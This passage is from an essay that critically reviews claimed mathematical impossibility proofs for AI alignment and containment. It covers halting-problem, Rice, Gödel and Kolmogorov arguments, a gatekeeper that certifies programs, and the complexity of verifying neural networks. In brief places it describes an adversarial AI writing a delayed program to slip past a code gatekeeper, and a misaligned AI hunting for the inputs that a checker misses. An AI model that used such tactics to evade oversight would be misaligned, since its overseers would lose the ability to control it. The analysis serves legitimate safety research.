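Defenders could answer that the telescope's operators know which error to measure. One defender cites a Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight even though two earlier disasters had led to tighter controls, and says that failures happen where nobody thought to look. This is a good reason to doubt that any control system is perfect, but it doesn't establish that overlooked errors must accumulate until everyone is dead. Adding components also doesn't always make errors harder to suppress. Elephants have far more cells than mice and live much longer, but they don't get proportionally more cancer, apparently because they evolved better defences.

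When a reader asked for the proof of the fifth step, a defender replied that the proof uses an unfamiliar formal language and asked for patience. The summary aims only to show that the argument is plausible. The fifth step, which would have to play the role of conservation of energy in the argument, therefore still needs a proof.

The steps about physical needs are also weaker than they look. A chip factory needs deadly chemicals inside its walls, not across the whole planet, and machines could use the rest of the solar system. Ellen answers that some machines would stay, and that those would be enough to kill us. A reader offered the treatment of cattle in India as an example of restraint that has lasted for generations, despite the obvious material benefit of eating them. Ellen replied that machines would need to show such restraint almost without exception. Ellen is right if any unrestrained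 group can grow unchecked, but that again depends on the fifth step.

One commenter suggested that an aligned machine which accepted the argument would shut itself down to protect people. A defender of the argument replied that the machine might have other goals, or might stop caring about people once it concluded that alignment couldn't last. But if it still cared mainly about people when it reached that conclusion, it would have a strong reason to shut down. If it did, people would survive even though no capable machine would stay aligned forever.

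Landry estimates that the process would take less than 500 years. This estimate depends on how often harmful variants arise and how well the machine suppresses them, which can only be determined from evidence. The argument makes it plausible that a self-sufficient machine would have to work continually to stay aligned, but it doesn't prove that this work must fail.

### Predicting a smarter machine

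Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Pessimism about AI Safety* that alignment requires prediction, and that it may be impossible to predict machines smarter than us. They start with a set of acceptable outcomes, such as those in which humanity survives. A safety-prediction algorithm for a machine would determine in advance whether running the machine leads to an outcome in the set.

They argue that any such algorithm for a highly intelligent machine must be simpler than the machine, and that an intelligent enough machine could run any procedure simpler than itself. So before deliberating about a harmful action, the machine could use the algorithm to learn with certainty how its deliberation would end. But they think no intelligent system can do this, because the only way to find out how a deliberation will end is to weigh the reasons. They conclude that no such algorithm exists.

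The argument seems to use "predict the result" in two senses, knowing some property of the result and knowing the exact decision. In the first sense, intelligent systems can sometimes predict the results of their own deliberations with certainty, so the argument's first premise is false. For example, a chess program with a fixed filter that blocks illegal moves could check the filter's code before choosing a move and be certain that the move will be legal. In the second sense, the premise may be true, but a safety check doesn't have to reveal the exact decision.

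Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum anticipate part of this. They agree that nobody needs to predict the next move of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, to know that the move will bring it closer to winning. But they say that this is still a prediction and needs some basis. For the chess program, the basis is the filter's code. A filter that would guarantee humanity's survival is much harder to find, because survival depends on what happens in the world after the machine acts.

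Knowing the machine's goals might provide another basis for prediction, but they object that goals learned in training are uncertain. A robot trained to find a red square in a labyrinth may instead have learned to seek red, and may start painting the ground if given red paint. They grant that a known, hard-wired goal would solve the prediction problem, but consider it a technological fantasy. This concession greatly narrows their argument, which was supposed to cover any sufficiently intelligent machine, however it was built. They are left arguing that alignment is unattainable with current training methods.

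Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also concede that the premise about deliberation rests on intuition, and that the argument doesn't affect predictions that are merely probable. People can be fairly confident, without deliberating, that they won't have ice cream for dinner. To cast doubt on probable predictions too, they cite the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ashby, often summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They infer that anything able to control an AI would have to be about as complex as the AI, and so just as dangerous.

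The theorem is weaker than the slogan. Roughly, the simplest of the best possible regulators always gives the same response to the same state of the system, but many different states can share a response. A fuse has only two responses, carrying the current or cutting it off, yet it can protect a circuit that powers a supercomputer. A fuse can't make the supercomputer pursue a chosen purpose, but it shows that limiting a system doesn't always require matching its complexity.

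### From a class of networks to one network

Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, offers a proof about neural networks. A class of networks is a universal approximator if, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, some network in the class matches the function to within that tolerance. Yao argues that almost all smooth functions are full of "catastrophes", points where a tiny change in input drastically changes behaviour. A class that can approximate every function must be able to approximate these functions too. Yao adds that real tasks are also catastrophic, and concludes that every useful network must have dense catastrophic failures.

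Universal approximation is a property of a class of networks, and individual networks in the class needn't share it. Polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval, including ones that oscillate wildly, but the polynomial 2x + 1 is a straight line. Similarly, a class of networks that contains unstable members also contains stable ones, such as a network whose weights are all zero, which gives the same answer to every input. That network isn't useful, so Yao needs his claim about real tasks in order to rule out networks that are both useful and stable.

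Yao's evidence for that claim is adversarial examples, which are inputs with imperceptible changes that make a network give a wrong answer. They are a serious weakness of trained networks, but the instability is in the network's answer, not in the task. When a tiny change to a photograph of a cat makes a network answer "truck", the picture still shows a cat, and people still see one. Engineers can also limit the weights in each layer so that a network's output never changes by more than its input does. Such a network may be less capable, but Yao would have to prove that it can't be useful.

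One of Yao's theorems concerns a network chosen at random from a class of very complex networks. Developers don't choose networks at random, and Yao accepts that training favours stable regions, though he says this guarantees nothing on unfamiliar inputs. The mathematics behind the theorem is also doubtful. Yao cites Hassler Whitney for the claim that the singularities of typical smooth functions are dense. But Whitney showed that typical maps from one plane to another have only folds, which lie along curves, and cusps, which are isolated points, so their singularities are not dense.

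Yao counts the boundaries in ReLU networks where the slope of the output changes. He calculates that in a network with 100 neurons and two inputs, over 40% of the input space is catastrophically unstable. But a change of slope isn't necessarily dangerous. Two ReLUs can compute the absolute value |x|, whose slope changes at zero, yet moving x by 0.01 never changes the output by more than 0.01. In one example, Yao's formula sets the maximum safe complexity at about 0.00003 parameters. Even a network with one parameter exceeds that limit, so the formula can't distinguish dangerous networks from harmless ones.

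Yao compares his result to the second law of thermodynamics, which rules out another kind of perpetual motion machine. The second law applies to each individual machine, but none of Yao's premises covers every useful network that someone could build. They apply to classes, to random members of classes and to the networks people have trained so far.

### Undefined, unsolvable and insufficient

In a November 2026 paper, Großmann makes three arguments instead of relying on a single theorem: that alignment isn't well defined, that it can't be solved where people do define it, and that solving it wouldn't be enough to make society safe.

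Großmann warns against inferring misalignment from bad outcomes. Suppose an AI in 2000 had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, just as its users intended. If transformers later caused severe harm, a critic who judged only by consequences would have to call that AI misaligned in retrospect. Großmann thinks people should define the target in advance, which is hard when human values conflict and keep changing. This difficulty is a strong objection to making "aligned with human values" the goal of a proof. It is a weaker objection to a specific written target, and he accepts that developers can write one for a narrow task, such as restricting an agent to a list of approved actions.

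He argues that alignment is insufficient by pointing to feedback loops and the behaviour of groups. In predictive policing, a program sends more police to an area, they observe more crime there, and the program then sends even more police. He also cites an experiment in which organisations of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents did, but scored worse on ethical criteria. He notes that none of the group studies he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Even if they had been, the results would show that alignment doesn't guarantee a good society, and an individual machine could still keep to its purpose.

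Großmann's claim that alignment is unsolvable comes closest to an impossibility result. He argues that even rare failures add up: if a system fails once in ten million uses and people use it a billion times a day, it fails a hundred times a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on how bad each failure is and whether it spreads. He also argues that checking has limits, citing worst-case theorems which show that no general procedure can certify every system efficiently, or in some settings at all. He concedes that these theorems don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify, so narrow successes remain possible.

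## What the halting problem shows about checking a machine

Großmann points out that in some settings no procedure can certify every system. This rests on a kind of theorem that goes back to 1936, when Alan Turing proved that the halting problem is undecidable. Several papers on AI safety turn this result into a proof that nobody can check whether a machine is aligned. Most of their mathematics is correct, but a theorem about all possible programs may not apply to the one program somebody wants to run.

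Turing's argument starts by assuming that there is a program D that takes the text of any program, plus an input, and always correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever". Someone could then write a second program, G, that takes the text of a program and uses D to check whether that program halts when its input is its own text. G goes into an endless loop if D outputs "halts", and stops if D outputs "runs forever". When G runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what D predicts. D is therefore wrong about G, which contradicts the assumption that D is always correct, so D can't exist.

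This result concerns all programs at once, and particular programs can still be easy to decide. A program that only prints 1 halts, and one that repeats a single instruction forever doesn't. Half of the problem is also solvable in general, because anyone who runs a halting program for long enough will see it halt. But no procedure can confirm, for every program that never halts, that it never will. If one could, running both procedures side by side on any program until one of them finished would solve the halting problem.

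### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies the halting problem to AI safety. Given any program M and input w, one can write a new program that first simulates M on w in isolation and then performs a harmful action. The new program does harm exactly when M halts on w, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful action. A verifier that could tell for every program whether it does harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such verifier exists.

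Alfonseca and colleagues need more than this to conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence. They call a machine containable only if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise, so the strategy must be complete as well as sound. Keeping every machine switched off would be sound but not complete, so it doesn't meet their definition. They also assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program, and that its programming language includes an operation that harms people. But a program needn't use every operation in its language. For example, most programming languages have a command for deleting files, but many programs written in them never use it.

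Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result from harm to almost any kind of behaviour. If a property of programs is semantic and non-trivial, no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. "Semantic" means that the property depends only on what the program computes, so two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. "Non-trivial" means that at least one program has the property and at least one lacks it. The proof uses the same trick as before. Suppose that a program which never outputs anything lacks the property, and that some program q has it. Then "run M on w, and after that behave like q" has the property exactly when M halts on w. (If the silent program has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.)

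An alignment property that concerns a machine's outputs is normally both semantic and non-trivial, so Rice's theorem refutes the strong verifiability claim for arbitrary programs. But people often state the theorem too broadly. Alfonseca and colleagues leave out the word "semantic" and apply the theorem to every non-trivial property of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Melo and colleagues include the word but count "reaches a certain internal state" as semantic, although two programs with identical outputs can differ in their internal states. The restriction to semantic properties matters because anyone can check a property of a program's text, and sometimes the text guarantees the behaviour. For example, anyone can check whether a program contains an instruction to delete files, and a program with no such instruction and no other way of deleting files will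 never delete one.

### What watching can confirm

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) identifies which half of the checking problem can still be solved. In the paper's setup, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper who can read the code decides which ones may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitting programs and another for forbidding them, and must back every verdict with a certificate, which is a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. For example, a certificate that a program opens a safe could be the number of steps the program takes to open it. The gatekeeper checks this by running the program for that many steps.

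He considers three rules: never open the safe, never let a published report depend on which of two secret memos the program received, and eventually answer every request. For each rule, he asks whether certificates could cover every violation and whether they could cover every case of compliance.

| Rule | Certificates for every violation? | Certificates for every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
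| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Never reveal the secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of the three, judged only on the first T steps | Yes, for about T steps of work | Yes, for about T steps of work |

The first row follows from the halting problem. Consider a program that simulates M on w and opens the safe if M halts. This program is safe exactly when M never halts on w. If certificates covered every safe program, they would therefore confirm every case in which a program runs forever, and no procedure can do that. Secrecy is harder to check because even a leak can't always be confirmed. Suppose a program publishes a 0 when it has the first memo, but when it has the second, publishes a 0 only if some long computation halts. If the computation never halts, the two reports differ and reveal which memo the program has, but an observer can never rule out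 that the second report is late. For similar reasons, neither responsiveness nor a lack of it can always be confirmed, since there is always another request to come and an unanswered one may still get a reply.

Pérez-Acle then proves a general test for rules about visible behaviour. Certificates can cover all the programs in a category exactly when a program belongs to it by showing at least one of a listable set of finite records. "Opened the safe" passes this test, but "never opened the safe" doesn't. He advises people who write rules to require something that a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts, because nothing it does later can undo the compliance. This advice is useful where it applies, but much of what people want from an aligned machine is of the form "never do X".

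He also gives a short, readable program whose safety was an open problem when he wrote. It checks the even numbers from 4 up and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes, so the program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. He ran it for up to a million steps without seeing a violation, and no counterexample exists below 4 × 10^18, but neither fact proves that the program is safe.

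Cases like this can become provable. According to a Chinese news story, 新智元's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker version of Goldbach's conjecture, and the proof passed a formal check by computer. The weaker version says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The proof doesn't certify Pérez-Acle's program, because a number with an odd number of prime factors may not be prime (8 = 2 × 2 × 2, for example). But it does certify a similar program that opens the safe only if it finds a counterexample to the weaker version, which nobody could have certified before the proof.

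A time limit makes all three rules decidable, since the gatekeeper can run the program for the whole T steps and see. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can always be right and also much faster than this. For any checker, someone can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verdict predicts. If the verdict arrives with time to spare, it is wrong. He tried eight checkers against programs built in this way, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one that simulated the whole run was right every time, and the seven quicker ones were wrong every time. So in the worst case, reading the code first is no quicker than running it in a sandbox that blocks the safe. (What this costs for a machine with a large memory is the subject of the next section.)

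Random programs are rarely this hard to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million of them, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and about 1.6% were unsafe. A test that checked only the first 8 steps missed none of the unsafe programs at the shortest length and 30.2% of them at the longest. The highest miss rate at any length fell to 2.9% with 16 steps and 0.2% with 32. With 64 steps the test missed two programs across all lengths, and with 128 or more it missed none.

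However long the secrecy test ran, it wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on their length. Every wrongly rejected program that was examined published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so the two reports had different lengths no matter when the test stopped.

The results for safety are encouraging about accidents, but not about an AI that is trying to get past the gatekeeper. Such an AI could write a program that counts down from a billion before opening the safe, which a random generator would almost never produce. Pérez-Acle says that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones, and that the simulations don't estimate how deployed agents behave.

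A gatekeeper can deal with such programs by refusing them. Pérez-Acle's last theorem separates the programs that the gatekeeper must admit from the larger set that it may admit. The gatekeeper can always reach a verdict, admitting every required program and no forbidden one, exactly when some decidable list contains all the required programs and none of the forbidden ones. If it may leave some programs without a verdict, the list need not be decidable, as long as every program on it has a certificate. For instance, suppose the only programs the gatekeeper must admit are those that load a number and return it. It can recognise these from their text, admit them and refuse everything else, including the Goldbach program.

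Engineers already work like this. The Linux operating system admits certain extensions to its core only if an automatic verifier can prove them safe, so it rejects some safe ones. A safe list can exclude a large share of safe machines. In an exhaustive study of tiny machines, Pérez-Acle found that the crudest list, which admits only machines with no forbidden operation anywhere in them, admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. An undecidability theorem can't establish whether a list for advanced AI would leave out every machine worth having.

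### Designers choose the program

The main reply to all these theorems is that designers can choose which program to use. Kuhn considers this reply in *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, a shorter sequel to the essay he wrote with Hellrigel-Holderbaum. People build reliable calculators, even though no algorithm can predict for every system whether it will behave like a calculator. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, because one possible system runs an arbitrary program and behaves like a calculator only if that program halts.

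Another undecidable problem supports the reply. A busy beaver is a very simple computer that leaves the most marks on its tape among all those with the same number of states that eventually halt. Alfonseca and colleagues used busy beavers to convey how hard containment would be, and noted that it was still unknown whether about 40 of the five-state machines halt. In 2024 an online collaboration finished proving which five-state machines halt, even though no program can answer the question for machines of every size.

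Kuhn accepts the point about calculators but argues that to guarantee an AI is safe, developers would still have to show at least that it won't use arbitrary programs as it works, because if it does, its behavior will be unpredictable. This seems too strong. A web browser runs whatever programs websites send it, and nobody can predict in general which of them will halt. Bugs aside, its designers can still stop those programs from reading the files on a user's disk by giving them no instruction that does so.

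Undecidability can arise even for a single fixed machine if it accepts infinitely many inputs. Suppose a machine takes any program as its input, simulates it, and does harm once the simulation ends. No procedure can sort all of its inputs into dangerous and harmless ones. This case best supports the argument of Alfonseca and colleagues, who assume that a superintelligence takes the state of the world as its input and that this state can be arbitrarily complex. But this machine is dangerous because somebody put a harmful action after the simulation, and a designer can leave that action out.

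Harmful abilities may be much harder to leave out of an advanced AI than out of a browser. "Read a file" is a separate instruction, but "persuade someone to do something terrible" isn't, because a machine that can write helpful emails already has every instruction it needs to write manipulative ones. The calculator reply therefore shows that the halting problem doesn't rule out a machine that is both capable and provably aligned, but it doesn't show that anyone can build one.

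Melo and colleagues propose building AIs from parts already proved safe. They allow only combinations that preserve the desired property, so the proof covers every machine built this way, of which there are infinitely many. Their simplest example is halting. Each layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a network with finitely many layers always stops.

The proposal gets from guaranteed halting to alignment by adding a filter. The judge function (the program that serves as the specification) checks each output of the network, and if it rejects one, the system returns a substitute that is known to pass. The network's internal workings don't matter, because the system releases only outputs that pass. The network must be guaranteed to halt because otherwise it might never produce an output to check.

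Melo and colleagues identify loops as the weak point. A language model might keep generating text forever, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of steps. But if someone builds an agent that calls the model repeatedly, the whole agent may never stop, and the filter has checked only one output at a time. Some reasoning methods add the word "Wait" when the model is about to stop, to make it reason for longer. Melo and colleagues suggest a global step counter that forces the system into a final state, and a utility function in which the penalty for running grows until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter guarantees halting, but the utility function seems to do so only if the machine already follows it faithfully, which is part of what they wanted to prove.

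They also say that once halting is guaranteed, other properties, including alignment, become decidable. This is true of their networks, whose inputs have a fixed size, but an example of Pérez-Acle's shows that guaranteed halting isn't enough when inputs can be any size. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs M on w for n steps, and outputs 1 if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This program halts on every input, but it always outputs 0 exactly when M never halts on w, so no procedure can decide for all such programs whether they always output 0.

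Even then, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge, the machine's alignment is only decidable, and the check may find that it is not aligned. The hard part is the judge function, which must recognise a harmful output from the output itself and whatever context it receives. There must also always be a safe output to substitute. A chatbot can usually decline to answer, but a self-driving car at 70 miles an hour has no "do nothing" output that is always safe. Outputs that are acceptable individually may also be harmful together, so a judge function for an agent has to consider the whole series.

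### One machine or every finite machine

Gumbau Mezquita objects that Melo and colleagues have only moved the difficulty. He relies on a 1950 theorem by the logician Boris Trakhtenbrot. In logic, a structure is a collection of objects with relations between them, such as computers and the relation "is connected to". Some sentences are true in every finite structure. For instance, any finite queue of people has someone at the front. Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can list all the sentences that are true in every finite structure, even if it runs forever.

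The proof encodes a computation as a structure. For any program M, there is a sentence describing a grid of times and memory cells in which the first row is M's starting state, each later row follows from the previous one by M's instructions, and M halts at the end. If M halts, its complete run is a finite structure that satisfies the sentence, and if M never halts, no finite structure does. The sentence's negation is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when M runs forever, and no procedure can confirm every case in which a program never halts.

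Gumbau Mezquita correctly concludes that no general algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations, but he concedes that exhaustive search can decide the question for any one fixed finite structure. When Melo and colleagues check one machine, they need a guarantee only for that machine. The theorem applies only when there is no limit on memory, and a real computer has a particular amount. Even if its owners may upgrade it, a limit of, say, a trillion gigabytes leaves only finitely many configurations of memory to consider.

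His answer is that an AGI needs the universal guarantee because it may turn itself into any finite configuration next. That argument, which a later section examines, applies only to machines that change themselves. Needing a universal guarantee also doesn't make it impossible to prove. Programmers routinely use mathematical induction to prove that a sorting algorithm works on lists of every finite length, without checking each length separately. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a method that works for every sentence, but a designer needs a proof of only one.

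### True but unprovable

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 is the other classic source of impossibility arguments. It shows that any consistent formal system (a set of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can check) that includes basic arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Suppose such a system proved only true statements and could prove, for every program that never halts, that it never halts. Someone could then find out whether any given program halts by running it while searching the system's proofs for one showing that it never does. No method can do this for every program, so some programs run forever without the system being able to prove it. If one of these programs would open a safe only on halting, it is harmless because it never opens the safe, but the system can't prove that.

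Pérez-Acle shows how to construct, for any sound rulebook, a program that is safe but can't be certified. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound rulebook can't contain such a certificate, because the program would then open the safe and the certificate would be false. The search therefore never ends, and the program never opens the safe. He built these programs for four simple certifiers, and each program was less than a thousand characters longer than its certifier.

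But for anyone who accepts that the rulebook is sound, this argument is itself a proof that the program will keep the safe shut. The program's safety is unprovable only within that particular rulebook. A stronger rulebook that includes the assumption that the first is sound can prove it, though there are other safe programs that the stronger rulebook can't prove safe.

A group led by the computer scientist Hector Zenil draws a much larger conclusion from Gödel's theorem. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, argue in four steps:

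1. An AGI must be able to carry out any computation, so it operates within a formal system that contains true but unprovable statements.
2. As it explores problems, it will encounter such statements and have to decide about them using rules of thumb or outside information.
3. This may lead to unpredictable outcomes.
4. Any system of constraints placed on it is also incomplete, so no finite hierarchy of controls can guarantee alignment.

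The second and third steps don't show that the machine will do anything wrong. A machine that meets an unprovable statement can report the answer as unknown and continue working, as mathematicians do with open problems. If it does guess, its guesses can be unpredictable and still stay within known limits, just as a chess program's moves can be hard to predict but are always legal. The fourth step fails because a constraint, such as a lock on a laboratory door, can block an action without settling every mathematical question.

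The 2026 journal version, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, relies more on the halting problem. Its supplement contains a proof that the controllability of AI agents is undecidable, and the group infers from this that forced alignment is impossible. But undecidability doesn't make every system uncontrollable, just as Turing's theorem doesn't imply that every program runs forever.

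Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues think misalignment is inevitable, so they want to manage it by running many AI agents with different goals to keep any single agent from dominating. They say that the probability of all the agents turning harmful together falls exponentially with their number. If ten agents each have an independent 10% chance of turning harmful, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. But the chance that at least one does is about 65%, and the calculation doesn't show whether the others could stop it. The agents may also fail together if they learned from similar data, and the group suggests that similar data may explain the similarities between the models it tested. If Gödel's theorem did make every sufficiently general AI uncontrollable, this remedy would fail too, because a collection of interacting agents is also a computer system.

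Their experiments don't test the theorem. The group had language models debate ten ethical topics, such as euthanasia and the exploitation of the Earth, and analysed 1,029 comments. In the debates between commercial models, a human argued provocatively. In the debates between open models, two of the models were told to do so. The open models changed their opinions more often and produced a wider range of ideas, but the group acknowledges that the second provocateur probably explains some of the greater variability. And a wider range of opinions in a debate is weak evidence that a group of agents could restrain a dangerous member.

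*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) gives a version of the argument based on information. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan encodes a single interaction with an AI as a string x, containing the input, the output and the policy that the output should obey. He proves that every sound formal system has a threshold for n above which it can't prove any statement of the form "x obeys the policy, and K(x) is greater than n".

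To see why, suppose the system could prove such a statement for some very large n. A short program could then search through the system's proofs until it found a proof of one, and print the x in question. That program needs a fixed number of bits plus about log n bits to write down n. For large n this total is far less than n, so x has a description shorter than n bits, which contradicts the statement.

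The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all the policy-compliant interactions above a given complexity. The system can't prove the statement only because it can't prove the second half, that x's complexity, K(x), is greater than n. It would be equally unable to prove "x is a string, and K(x) is greater than n". It may still be able to prove that x obeys the policy. Suppose the policy is that a car never exceeds 50 miles an hour. A log of a billion random speeds between 0 and 50 has very high complexity, but a simple program can verify it by reading each entry. More generally, whenever a finite computation can check the policy, a formal system with basic arithmetic can prove every case of compliance by writing that computation out.

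Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output. This is sensible, but it also shows the problem with his inference. If a fixed verifier can accept those proofs, it can certify the outputs that come with them, however complex those outputs are.

These Gödel-style arguments show at most that for every sound formal system there is some safe program whose safety it can't prove. To show that a particular AI's safety is unprovable, someone would need an argument about that AI. No such argument exists for a fixed machine with finite memory and a specification that a program can check on each output. The machine has finitely many states and finitely many possible inputs at each step, so if it meets the specification, a complete list of the cases is a proof. This includes today's neural networks, even though nobody designed their weights with a proof in mind. The halting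 problem therefore doesn't prevent anyone from checking one, but the list of cases may be far too long to write down.

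## How much computing it takes to check a finite machine

Complexity theory can describe how long it takes to check a finite machine. It sorts problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. Several papers use it to argue that nobody could ever have enough time or memory to check an advanced AI.

### P, NP, coNP and PSPACE

P contains the yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether a list of numbers is in order, because a list twice as long takes about twice as long to check.

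NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. The standard example, 3-SAT, has n switches and a list of conditions, each about three of the switches, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is on, or switch 7 is off". The problem is to decide whether any setting meets every condition. Anyone given such a setting can check it quickly, but finding one may be much harder because there are 2^n settings to try.

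For problems in coNP, every "no" answer has a short proof. Many safety questions are in coNP. If a machine without memory misbehaves on some input, that input proves that the machine isn't safe, but if it behaves well on every input, there may be no short proof that it's safe.

PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Machines with memory often lead to problems like this. Suppose a thermostat has a 100-bit counter that goes up by one at each step, and it reverses its answers when the counter is full. At a trillion steps per second, the reversal comes after 40 billion years. A record of all those steps is far too long to be a certificate, but a checker could simulate them using little more memory than the thermostat has. (For this thermostat, reading the program would be quicker.)

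A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time program for 3-SAT could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. Most computer scientists doubt that P equals NP, but nobody has proved that the two classes differ, or even that P differs from PSPACE.

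### Checking a neural network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that even simple questions about ReLU networks are NP-complete, such as whether any input in a given range produces an output in a given range.

The idea of the proof is to turn a 3-SAT problem into a network. Each switch becomes an input x, which is 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", so "switch 7 is off" becomes 1 − x₇. For a condition with parts a, b and c, the network computes

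1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c),

which is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if all three are false. If there are k conditions, the network adds up the k results, and the total is k exactly when the switches meet every condition. The inputs must not take values like 0.5, but a few more ReLUs can prevent this. For example, two of them can compute |2x − 1|, which for x between 0 and 1 equals 1 only at the two ends. So a fast program for questions about networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Showing that a network *never* gives a bad output is the opposite question, so it is coNP-complete.

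This doesn't mean every network is hard to check. A ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. Once a checker knows which one each ReLU does, it only has to solve linear equations and inequalities, which is easy. But 300 ReLUs have 2^300 possible combinations, or about 10^90. Katz and colleagues tested their program on networks of about this size, taken from a prototype system that stops drones from colliding with other aircraft. The program could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could.

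The program rarely needs to try all the combinations. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, it starts with a standard method for linear problems and temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input. It then fixes the inconsistencies, splitting the problem into two cases only when a fix requires it. Newer programs also calculate the range of values that each ReLU can receive. If a ReLU's input always lies between 2 and 5, it never outputs zero, so the program doesn't need to consider two cases. If this settles 280 of the 300 ReLUs, the other 20 leave about a million combinations, which a laptop can check.

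Researchers compare these programs in a regular competition called VNN-COMP. Its networks have included image classifiers with millions of weights, but the questions about them are usually narrow. A typical question is whether a classifier gives the same answer after any tiny change to one photograph. Tiny changes leave most ReLUs settled, which makes these questions much easier than questions about all possible photographs. A language model can have thousands of times more weights, and a rule like "never help anyone commit a crime" applies to every possible input, not just a small region around one.

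Language models are transformers, networks in which each position in a text can draw on information from other positions. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), only a few papers have dealt with verifying transformers. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied a simplified version that uses fixed-precision numbers and in which each position copies only from the highest-scoring position. They asked whether any text makes such a transformer answer "yes", which is a safety check if "yes" stands for a forbidden output.

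Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a program can solve with an exponential amount of memory. It is this hard because a transformer whose size is polynomial in N can count up to 2^(2^N), which is about 10^308 when N is 10. They used this ability to count to build small transformers that output "yes" only for texts of doubly exponential length.

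This result matters less for real language models, which accept texts only up to some maximum length, far below 10^308 symbols. But a length limit doesn't make checking easy. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) proves that when inputs have a maximum length, deciding whether a transformer avoids a given output on all of them is coNP-complete, even if the transformer has only two attention layers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words and a limit of 1,000 words, there are about 10^5,000 possible texts. Running the model on one text shows whether that text produces the output, but showing that no text does may take far longer.

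### The worst machine and the worst input

*The Alignment Trap* uses this kind of hardness to argue that alignment is out of reach. Yao takes a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and describes a machine that reads m bits and acts safely exactly when those bits make the formula true. The machine is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for every setting of its variables, and deciding whether it is is coNP-complete. Allowing an error rate below 2^(−m) doesn't make the problem easier, because a single bad input out of 2^m already exceeds that rate.

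The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that capable systems are expressive, meaning they can carry out any such formula. But a system that can carry out every formula can also carry out the easy ones, so designers can choose a machine that is easy to check, as in the reply to the halting problem. Yao partly accepts this, since he lists systems that are "safe by construction" among the possible ways forward.

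Yao also assumes that society will tolerate less error as AI becomes more powerful. He suggests a limit of one error in a billion, and points out that a machine making 1,000 decisions a second would still fail every 11.6 days. (This treats every error as a catastrophe.) He says that this limit falls within the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. But the proof covers only error rates below 2^(−m), and one in a billion is below 2^(−m) only if m is at most 29. A machine that reads 29 bits has about 540 million possible inputs, and a laptop can try them all. For a more complex machine, the limit is too high for the proof to apply. To fix this, Yao would have to show that the tolerable error rate falls about as fast as 2^(−m), but he assumes only that it approaches zero.

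Yao anticipates the objection that worst-case results often don't matter in practice. Quicksort, a common sorting method, is slow on a few unusual lists and fast on nearly all others. He replies that a powerful misaligned AI would search for the unusual cases, and that a single failure could be final. This is a good reason to care about the worst input to a given machine, but the hardness result is about the machines that are hardest to check.

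The reply is more convincing for machines that nobody designed to be easy to check, such as today's language models, and more convincing still if the designer wants an unsafe machine to pass inspection. Some proposed limits on filters and audits rest on cryptographic assumptions, which are conjectures that certain problems take too long to solve in practice.

### Hardness results are conditional

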